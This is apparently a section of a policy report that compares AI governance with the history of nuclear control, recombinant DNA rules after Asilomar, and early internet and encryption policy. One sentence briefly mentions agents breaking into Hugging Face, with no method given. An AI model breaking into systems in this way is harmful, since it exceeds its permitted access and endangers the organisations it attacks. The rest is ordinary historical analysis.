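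Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split, and by March 1939 teams in New York and Paris had confirmed that this released about two neutrons for each one absorbed. Szilárd urged physicists to keep such results secret, and many did. But Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris team, refused, and Grace found that his publication caused several governments to start weapons programmes. She thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, though it fell so far behind for other reasons that the delay may not have mattered.

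Szilárd also wanted money for research. He and Enrico Fermi needed about $35,000 worth of uranium and graphite to attempt a chain reaction, but the army and navy both turned him down, as the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* recounts. He then helped Albert Einstein write a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939 and reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Einstein's Nuclear Warning* (2005). Einstein thought a chain reaction was almost certain soon, but bombs were "much less certain". He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. He asked Roosevelt to secure a supply of ore and speed up research, but did not ask for any restraint.

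An adviser delivered the letter on 11 October. Eight days later Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, wrote that he had found it "of such import" that he had convened a board to investigate. The physicists got $6,000. Full-scale work on a bomb began only in December 1941, and Grace found no sign that Roosevelt's committee had caused the acceleration. British scientists had more influence, because they had reported earlier that year that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. Einstein's warning was enough to get a committee and a small grant, but officials wanted evidence that the weapon would work before they spent heavily on it.

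### Hiroshima and international control

Several scientists tried to prevent an arms race before anyone had used the bomb. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. The two leaders agreed instead to keep it secret and to have Bohr watched. In 1945 Szilárd tried and failed to persuade James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, to support international control. That July he organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, tried to keep the petition from President Harry Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

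Szilárd had partly expected this. In January 1944 he wrote to Vannevar Bush, a senior government scientist, that unless someone used atomic weapons in the war, the public would not understand how destructive they were and so would not "pay the price of peace".

In August 1945 American atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and within months the American government was considering giving up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study plans for international control from 1944 to 1951, when ideas that would normally have seemed naive or extreme became official policy. They attribute this partly to the bombs, but also to a terrible war that had discredited ordinary politics, the founding of international bodies such as the United Nations, and campaigning by the famous scientists who had built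 the bomb.

The most detailed plan came from a committee led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. It relied on five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and executives from General Electric and Monsanto. In his covering letter to the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946) explained why the committee did not want to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban. Countries would still run plants that could make bomb material, and an agency with only police powers offered "little hope" of security. The committee proposed that an international authority own those plants and spread them among countries, so that no single country would gain too much if the scheme collapsed.

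Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. On 14 June 1946, he told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later with his own plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority, which also owns all uranium mines and refineries | An international authority, but private firms do the mining and refining | National governments |
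| What happens first | Countries share information in stages; the United States may go on making bombs for a time | A survey of uranium resources, including the Soviet Union's | All countries ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months |
| Punishment for cheating | Not specified | Swift and certain, with no veto in the Security Council | Under each country's own laws; the veto stays |

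Each side asked the other to take the larger initial risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone had agreed how to check on the Soviet Union. The commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December by ten votes to none, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

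Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several reasons would have been enough to make the negotiations fail. By the middle of 1946 American officials had lost hope and were negotiating for propaganda. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build his own bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from his files. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

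American leaders also thought they had plenty of time. Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He was counting partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he could not mention to people who doubted his estimate. Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

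This episode is stronger evidence than anything in the recent history of AI that official concern gives way to competition. Both governments knew what the weapon did to cities, and they still preferred an arms race to a treaty that might leave them weaker. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Inspectors and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

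President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. He wanted an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology while discouraging its use for weapons. The agency opened in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable, draw public attention away from bombs and secure American leadership. She considers it too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of those involved thought they could not stop it.

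At first, the agency's inspectors checked only particular plants and materials, often because a supplier had made this a condition of sale. Their work expanded greatly under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they could share in civil nuclear technology. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons for the time being but promised to negotiate on disarmament.

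The treaty followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which had come close to disaster, and a Chinese bomb test in 1964, but no new disaster prompted it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the treaty became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other. Neither then had a lead to protect, and both gained if fewer countries had the bomb.

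The treaty seems to have helped. In 1960 John F. Kennedy, then running for president, feared that as many as 20 countries would be able to make nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. Only nine had them in 2023, and just three had acquired them after the treaty took effect, according to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Alliances and the threat of sanctions also discouraged countries from building bombs, so inspections were only part of the reason so few did. Inspections also could not stop North Korea, one of the world's poorest countries, from testing a bomb in 2006.

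### An agency with two jobs

At home, American politicians had argued about who should run the technology. A bill of October 1945 would have given the armed forces a large role, while one that Senator Brien McMahon introduced that December favoured civilians. Scientists campaigned for civilian control, but a spy scandal early in 1946 turned public opinion towards the military, and Truman's support for civilian control weakened. The Atomic Energy Act he signed in August was a compromise. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, gave the government a monopoly of bomb material and the plants that made it, and imposed strict secrecy even on the use of nuclear material for power.

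Reactor safety was a minor issue while the government owned every reactor. It became more important in 1954, when a new Atomic Energy Act let private companies build and run reactors under licence. Officials wanted American industry to lead the world in nuclear power, and Britain and the Soviet Union were already building power stations. Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it.

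These duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the commission's own safety advisers said they did not have enough information to be sure that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe, but the commission let construction begin. Trade unions sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the commission in 1961. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

In March 1957 the commission published WASH-740, its first estimate of how bad a reactor accident could be. The report considered a power station about 30 miles from a large city that released half of its radioactive products into the air. It estimated that in the worst case this would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. It judged such an accident extremely unlikely, but nobody had enough experience with reactors to know whether that was right.

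Six months later Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which mainly solved the industry's insurance problem. Private insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, and companies were reluctant to build without more. The government therefore promised up to another $500 million and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million, about 8 per cent of the worst-case property damage. The act guaranteed victims some compensation. But officials wanted nuclear power, and they responded to an expert warning of mass death by making reactors easier to build.

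Congress separated nuclear safety regulation from promotion in 1974, before any accident at an American nuclear power station had harmed the public. Experts and campaigners had weakened trust in the Atomic Energy Commission, which did both jobs. A federal court ruled in 1971 that it was not following environmental law properly, and at public hearings that began in 1972 some of its own scientists doubted that emergency cooling systems would work. The 1973 oil crisis gave politicians another reason to reorganise, because they wanted a stronger energy research agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety in January 1975, and another agency took over research and promotion.

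The American institute that tests AI models has a similar conflict, since it also has to protect American companies from foreign regulation.

### After Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

A reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in March 1979, after a valve stuck open and confused operators turned off the emergency cooling. Little radiation escaped, and Congress passed no law comparable to the one it passed after the Exxon Valdez spill. But an existing regulator had the power to act. It stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and required better training, clearer control rooms and evacuation plans. The industry also set up its own inspection body, because an accident at one company's plant could ruin every company.

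In a 1978 referendum, Austrians voted narrowly against opening their country's first nuclear power plant, which had already been built. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, a year after the explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, and their government closed the country's plants.

Chernobyl also showed governments that they could not rely on one another for warnings. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until two days after the explosion, when a Swedish power station had already detected the fallout. Within five months, members of the IAEA had agreed a convention that obliges countries to report accidents whose effects might cross borders. They did not agree a general convention on reactor safety until 1994. Under it, governments review one another's reports, but a poor review carries no penalty.

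### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

Governments owned nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies are building frontier AI. Szilárd had to ask the American government for a few thousand dollars, but AI companies can raise billions themselves, and officials often have to ask them what their systems can do. Civil nuclear power after 1954 is a closer match to AI, because private firms owned the reactors and the state licensed them. Several of the works Hatz reviews therefore draw on reactor regulation in their proposals for AI. They recommend, for example, that developers should have to show they have kept risks below a fixed limit, and that a single independent body should check this.

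Nuclear inspectors can also track physical material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and getting either is the hardest part of making one. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, which only a few companies can make. In a study that Hatz discusses, Mauricio Baker argues that inspectors could check on AI about as well as they check on nuclear weapons if they concentrated on chips. But chips give off no radiation, so they are easier to hide. And unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied, so a thief who copies its weights can use it without repeating the training.

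The danger of AI is also harder to see. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that its accident risks were "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming" than those of nuclear weapons. That is still true of human extinction, but less true of cyberattacks since British testers examined Mythos and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. However, visible danger may matter less than people who cite Hiroshima assume. It put international control on the agenda in 1945, but the issue stayed there for only about a year, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came a quarter of a century later.

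### An "IAEA for AI"

Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent in Senate testimony in May 2023. That month he and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar body for superintelligence. It would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, restrict their release and require audits.

The idea is popular among researchers, but most of those who examine it have doubts. Hatz found that they worry about:

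- the IAEA's own difficulty in enforcing its rules;
- software, which is harder to monitor than uranium;
- the speed of AI development, which an international body might not match;
- the large role of private companies;
- the lack of agreement among governments about how dangerous AI is.

Many of them would rather combine features of several institutions than copy one. Hatz thinks critics take the comparison too literally. She argues that nuclear history can be useful even where AI differs, because it offers ready-made concepts, warnings about what fails and proof that governments once considered very ambitious ideas. That is a fair defence, but her review cannot show that the comparison is a good one, because she searched for works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. People who saw no such lessons were unlikely to be among the 43.

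Writers have drawn different lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for AI agreements, concludes that negotiators should make it politically easier for countries to give up authority. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a powerful international monopoly.

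A more basic difficulty is that the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to IAEA inspectors. A similar agency for AI could help to stop frontier systems from spreading to new countries, but the systems that worry officials most are in the United States and China, which would have to accept inspection themselves. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are better precedents for that. The first to let each side inspect the other's missile bases was signed in 1987, 42 years after Hiroshima.

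## Genetic engineering: rules made before any known harm

The rules for genetic engineering came before the technology had hurt anyone, whereas nuclear regulation began after Hiroshima. In 1974 biologists voluntarily stopped certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Within two years the American government had adopted safety rules based on their advice, though the dangers they feared never appeared.

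### The experiment Berg postponed

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a doctoral student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described her project during a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York State. She planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in other animals, into E. coli, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene among people, so he contacted Berg and told him to stop.

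Yi (2025) writes in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg saw no real danger at first, but he consulted colleagues and suspended the work that winter. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA. Mertz used it to make the hybrid molecules she had planned, then destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) applied the method to bacterial genes, and by March 1973 they had bacteria copying recombinant DNA. Berg's laboratory lost its lead because it had held back, and Cohen and Boyer later became the legal inventors of the technique.

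Boyer announced the result that June at a conference in New Hampshire. Younger scientists there were worried, and the two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote to the National Academy of Sciences that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. The academy asked Berg to lead a committee on the problem.

In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. The paper admitted that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to draw up guidelines, and called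 for an international meeting.

Scientists had not tried to police themselves in this way since 1939, as Time's *DOOMSDAY* pointed out. Szilárd's appeal for secrecy failed that year, but nobody is known to have broken the 1974 moratorium. Some biologists were suspicious of it. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss biologist who had heard a colleague accuse the Americans of running a "closed shop", in which they would explore the technique while keeping others from using it. The request's narrow scope probably helped. Berg's committee kept the list of experiments short partly so that other scientists would accept it, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015).

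### Four days at Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 scientists attended, almost a third of them from outside the United States, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and military use of the technique. The scientists were to discuss whether the moratorium should end and how to work safely if it did.

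The participants had little evidence and argued fiercely. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists and their universities if the research harmed someone. Grace found that his talk frightened many listeners into agreeing on recommendations the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus, but the participants insisted on voting and approved the document overwhelmingly. Those who voted against it included Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter and then changed his mind.

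The participants agreed that most of the research should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, from "minimal" to "high". A scientist who wanted to put random pieces of monkey DNA into bacteria, for example, would need a "moderate risk" laboratory, with gloves, safety cabinets and air pressure kept low so that air flowed inwards, as well as bacteria that had difficulty multiplying outside the laboratory. This was because DNA from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, was thought more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The same experiment with frog DNA would normally need only a "low risk" laboratory, where the main rules were to keep visitors out, use cabinets for work that produced a spray, and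 avoid sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth.

A few experiments were to be postponed because no available laboratory seemed safe enough. These included copying DNA from the most dangerous disease organisms and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues called all these ratings provisional and expected scientists to raise or lower them as they learned more.

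### Rules attached to grants

The NIH issued its guidelines in the summer of 1976. They combined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with three levels of biological containment, based on how well the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory. At the middle biological level, scientists had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

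A scientist who broke the rules could lose NIH funding. This was a serious threat because the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research, but the threat did not apply to private companies. Boyer had helped found one of the first such companies, Genentech, in April 1976. Critics at the NIH's public hearing worried about this gap and about scientists writing the rules for their own experiments.

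Yet companies appear to have followed the guidelines voluntarily. Grace concludes that they did so more rigorously than most universities, because they had more money for safety and strong reasons to avoid an accident. The best-known breach was at a university, UCSF. Early in 1977, a researcher there trying to copy the rat insulin gene used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH had not yet certified. His colleagues noticed the mistake in February but kept working with the results for several weeks before destroying them. Yi describes an intense race to produce insulin, in which several groups hoped for commercial success, so a university could feel as much competitive pressure as a company.

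In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a new federal commission to regulate the work, while others wanted the existing health department to do it. None of the bills passed. Scientists, including Cohen, lobbied against them, and new experiments that year suggested that the laboratory strain of E. coli was unlikely to become dangerous. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that autumn. When Grace interviewed him, Berg recalled another reason the bills failed, which was that people lost interest in banning the research once they saw that it might make money. Congress learned of the reassuring evidence and the commercial prospects at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

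### The Cambridge jury

Cambridge, Massachusetts, did make the guidelines law. In 1976 Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory there, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected. The city council held two crowded hearings and then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also set up a citizens' panel to advise on whether the research was safe.

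In his memo to the council, the city manager reported that some people wanted the panel to include supporters and opponents of the research (Sullivan, 1976). The residents he chose included a nun who worked as a nurse, a structural engineer, a clerk, a doctor and a former mayor. None of them had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. They met twice a week for four months and, like a jury, heard the case for each side. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*, they spent 75 hours listening to at least 35 people and 25 hours deliberating.

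They unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that Vellucci tried to extend the ban by 90 days while the council considered the recommendations, but got only 30. In February 1977 the council adopted nearly all of them without a dissenting vote. The resulting ordinance also covered institutions that the NIH did not fund.

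The panel's work is good evidence that non-scientists could judge the risk sensibly. Its members had no career or discovery at stake, and they reached much the same conclusion as the experts. The law did not drive the industry away. In November 1980 the council revived the panel because Biogen, a Swiss-based company, wanted to manufacture in the city. Vellucci predicted that this "could become a giant industry" (McKibben, 1980). Cambridge is now one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

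### Why the rules loosened

European scientists did much to get the American rules relaxed. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an association of leading biologists, advised most of Western Europe to adopt the NIH guidelines but considered them the strictest rules anyone could need. Britain wrote its own rules, which required more physical containment and gave laboratory staff and members of the public seats on the national advisory body.

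EMBO's advisers began asking for looser rules in 1977. French officials then approved an experiment with virus DNA in a P3 laboratory, although American rules required a more secure P4 laboratory for the same work. That December, an EMBO representative told an NIH hearing in Washington that the American rules were too strict, and the New York Times reported that Europeans were already doing experiments that Americans could not. A month later, virologists from both sides of the Atlantic met in Ascot, England, and concluded that copying a virus's DNA in bacteria was no riskier than handling the virus itself. The NIH largely accepted their advice and relaxed its guidelines in December 1978, after which people who wanted special precautions had to show why they were needed.

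EMBO had also set up an experiment to test the danger directly. Researchers joined DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus, to bacterial DNA and measured how well the combined DNA infected mouse cells. None of the combinations was as infectious as the virus's own DNA. This strongly supported looser rules, but Cassata and de Chadarevian show that EMBO did not cite the result until 1980, after expert judgement and fear of falling behind had already led to the main relaxation. The new European laboratory in Heidelberg had meanwhile built a high-security facility for this research, which the looser rules soon made unnecessary.

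These guidelines fit well with Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions. They were cautious at the start, when scientists knew least, and the NIH could change them without asking Congress. A law would have been harder to relax, but also harder to weaken if evidence of harm had emerged.

### America and Europe part ways

By the 1980s companies wanted to release engineered organisms outdoors and sell them. In 1984 a federal judge blocked a planned trial of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, after the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued the government for failing to assess the environmental effects properly. In June 1986 the White House issued a general policy, the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology. It divided oversight, under existing laws, among the agencies that already regulated food, medicines, crops and pesticides. Officials reasoned that they should judge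 a product by its characteristics rather than by how it was made.

In April 1990 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted two directives, which are laws that each member state must put into effect. One covered work with genetically modified microbes in laboratories and factories. The other required anyone who wanted to release or sell a genetically modified organism to assess the risk and get official consent. Using genetic engineering was enough to bring an organism under the rules, even if a similar plant produced by ordinary breeding would have needed no consent.

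European caution alone does not explain the directives, since European scientists had been pressing Americans to relax only twelve years earlier. The crisis over "mad cow" disease cannot explain them either, because British ministers did not acknowledge a probable link to human deaths until 1996. The crisis does help explain why European governments later stopped approving new modified crops for several years.

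Politics and institutions explain more. The Reagan administration wanted fewer regulations and had a leading industry to protect. In Europe, the Green party entered the West German parliament in 1983, and Denmark passed a strict law on gene technology in 1986. In 1989 a court in the German state of Hesse stopped the chemical company Hoechst from operating an insulin plant because no law specifically allowed such factories. The European Community was trying to create a single market by the end of 1992, and different national rules would have obstructed it. So common rules appealed even to people who thought the technology safe, and the stricter countries had reason to insist that they be strict.

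The evidence also settled less than some people claimed. Laboratory experiments showed that weakened E. coli were safe to work with, but not how a new crop would behave in a field. Officials who had seen the same results could therefore reasonably disagree about what to do next.

### Restraint or control

Admirers of the Asilomar conference say the scientists there put public safety ahead of their own research. Berg told Grace that their openness won them public trust, and that having so many journalists there kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting. Other scientists she interviewed agreed that the conference had improved laboratory safety, which had become lax as people untrained in handling microbes entered the field. The scientists at Asilomar acted even though the chance of disaster seemed small and nobody could measure it.

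Critics say the scientists kept control by deciding what could be discussed. Many at Asilomar wanted to prevent outsiders from regulating them. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should direct the research, but did not. They also declined to publish a full account of one working group's disagreement alongside the main recommendations. Grace adds that scientists tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been affected.

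Both accounts are largely true. Baltimore and Berg thought the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and they may well be right, since people who disagreed about eugenics could still agree on safety measures such as gloves and air pressure. But the subjects it left out, including biological weapons and the editing of human genes, remained problems. The international ban on biological weapons took effect a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), yet the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme and used genetic engineering in it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies.

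It is also unclear whether the precautions would have prevented a real disaster. Grace imagines an organism escaping from a laboratory about once a month, and safety measures that halve the chance of escape. The measures halve the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if it can destroy civilisation, they only delay the end by about a month. Sceptics could call Asilomar a false alarm, and it is weak evidence that voluntary rules can contain a catastrophe, because no catastrophe arose to test them.

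### Asilomar's imitators

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, held an invitation-only conference on AI at Asilomar. The conference produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term risks, and thousands of people and organisations have since signed them.

Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, consider this a harmful use of a flawed model. They argue that the principles promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority today, and distracted from the harm AI was already doing. They also object that the public had no say in the agenda and that many of those involved stood to profit from AI. Participants at a meeting in 2000 to mark the original model's twenty-fifth anniversary had already concluded that commercial interests and polarised opinion had made it unsuitable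 for new controversies.

Their point about who took part is persuasive. They are less convincing when they contrast the speculative fears of 2017 with the well-understood laboratory risks of 1975, because Berg's committee had no evidence of actual harm either, and scientists at the time often called the danger speculative. The AI principles also covered some present-day concerns, such as people's control over their personal data.

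The order of events also differed. The biologists paused the experiments, met during the pause, and then got a funding agency to enforce what they had agreed. The AI conference started by writing principles and did not ask anyone to stop work. When the institute did call for a pause in 2023, it had no agency to enforce one.

### Which conditions AI meets

The biologists' agreement depended on circumstances that AI shares only in part.

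| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few groups can do the work | Yes, but the number was about to rise fast | Yes, a small number of companies |
| Little money is at stake | Mostly, though Stanford had applied for a patent | No |
| Leading scientists ask for restraint | Yes, with some dissent | Yes, with some dissent |
| The risky work is easy to separate from the rest | Yes, two types of experiment | Only partly, since one model has many uses |
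| One funder can enforce the rules | In the United States, largely the NIH | No |
| Tests can soon show whether the danger is real | Yes, for the laboratory bacteria | For hacking, yes; for loss of control, only partly |

AI meets the condition about scientists better than it once did. In 2015 Grace wrote that AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risk, but Hinton and Bengio have since done so. The small number of frontier developers should also help. The astronomer Martin Rees suspected that biologists found it easier to agree in 1975 because their field was small. But a frontier developer that pauses gives up far more than Berg did, and may fall behind a rival in another country.

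Commercial interests were not entirely absent even in 1974. That May, the New York Times reported that bacteria might be used to produce insulin. Stanford filed its patent application in November, four months after Cohen and Boyer signed the call for a moratorium. Berg knew about the application before the meeting and worried that publicity about it would derail the discussion of safety. The biologists reached agreement just before commercial interests came to dominate the field. Blue and Hogan quote Berg's later warning that "it will simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominate a field.

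AI has been past that point for years. Tests of engineered bacteria also made biologists less worried, while tests of AI models have made officials more worried about cyberattacks. Those results strengthen the case for limits, but they don't make companies accept them. The NIH could withhold a grant from a biologist who ignored its rules, but a government that wants to stop a private company from training a dangerous model needs either a law or the company's consent.

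## The internet: two decades of deliberate restraint

The American government set safety rules for genetic engineering before the technology had hurt anyone, but it chose to hold back from regulating the internet at a similarly early stage. Congress wrote this choice into law in 1996, President Bill Clinton made it the policy of every federal department in 1997, and Europe adopted a milder version. In 2023, several members of Congress called this restraint a mistake they did not want to repeat with AI.

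### Section 230

In 1995 a New York court ruled that a brokerage firm could sue Prodigy, an early online service, over an anonymous message accusing the firm of fraud. Prodigy removed offensive posts, and the court reasoned that this made it a publisher, like a newspaper. CompuServe, a rival that did not review content, had won a similar case in 1991. Online services therefore had a good reason not to moderate at all.

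Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Clinton signed in February 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what somebody else posts there. The site keeps this protection even if it removes material in good faith. The protection does not cover federal crimes, copyright infringement or the company's own statements. Congress's stated aim was to preserve a free market for the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

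Kenneth Zeran's case showed how far the protection went. In April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, somebody posted advertisements on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts joking about the attack and gave Zeran's telephone number. Zeran had nothing to do with the posts, but he was soon getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for being slow to remove them. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim, even though he had told the company about the posts. He could still have sued the person who wrote them, but nobody knew who that was.

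The rest of the Act was restrictive. People could be imprisoned for up to two years for showing children "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online. The Senate had voted 84 to 16 for criminal penalties, and in July 1995 Time had published a cover story on "cyberporn", based partly on a student's study that researchers soon discredited. On 26 June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of these rules because they would have suppressed a great deal of speech that adults had a right to. Nobody had challenged Section 230, so it survived and websites kept its protection.

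### The 1997 framework

Five days after that ruling, the Clinton White House published a framework for electronic commerce, in which it asked governments everywhere to take "a non-regulatory, market-oriented approach". It wanted companies to lead and, where possible, regulate themselves. It also wanted governments to avoid new taxes and unnecessary rules, and not to assume that the laws for telephones, radio and television suited the internet. In a directive printed in the White House's *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents* (1997), Clinton told federal departments to follow these principles. The law firm newsletter *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997) reports that Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, called the framework a commitment by government not to act.

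Clinton's team had once wanted the government to do much more. In December 1992 Al Gore, the incoming vice-president, said that the federal government should build the new high-capacity networks and later hand them to private industry. Simon, in an essay for the Wilson Quarterly, calls the team's change of position "an extraordinary turnabout". These officials had considered a large role for government and rejected it, so their restraint was deliberate.

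Unlike Collingridge, who feared that an industry would become too entrenched to control, they feared that bad rules would become too hard to remove. They wanted countries to agree quickly on a tariff-free internet, "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". They also thought the technology was changing so fast that most rules would be out of date by the time governments enacted them, an argument that opponents of AI regulation often make today.

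The restraint was selective, however. The same officials wanted strong copyright protection and common rules for electronic contracts, because businesses needed both. They preferred to watch individual experiments with electronic payments but accepted that the government might later have to protect consumers.

The European Union was a little stricter. Under a 2000 directive, a website was not liable for illegal material until it knew the material was there, but then had to remove it quickly. Zeran might well have won under that rule.

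### The fight over encryption

Clinton's officials were much less relaxed about encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government classed encryption as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles, so companies needed a licence to export it. By the 1990s, companies wanted to use it for online payments. Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, warned Congress that unbreakable encryption would let terrorists, drug traffickers and spies plan crimes without fear of wiretaps. He could point to Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 and had kept encrypted files on his laptop about a plot to blow up American airliners.

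In April 1993 the White House proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but every chip would have its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of that key. Police with legal authority could get both halves and listen in. Civil liberties groups, technology companies and scientists objected that this would make mass surveillance easier. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that American police could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the police access and keep the encryption. The administration gave up on the chip in 1996.

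The export controls failed too. Officials generally let companies sell only weak encryption abroad, with 40-bit keys, of which there are about a trillion. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one in eight days by trying keys on idle computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys available to Americans would have taken him more than 10²⁶ times as long. But foreigners could get strong encryption anyway. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had written a strong encryption program called PGP and given it away. The export rules did not cover books, so PGP's supporters published its code as a book that people abroad could scan.

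Officials told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, to register as an arms dealer before he published his encryption code. He sued, and in 1996 a federal court agreed that the Constitution protects code as speech. That year Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's. In January 2000 his administration lifted most of the remaining limits on retail products.

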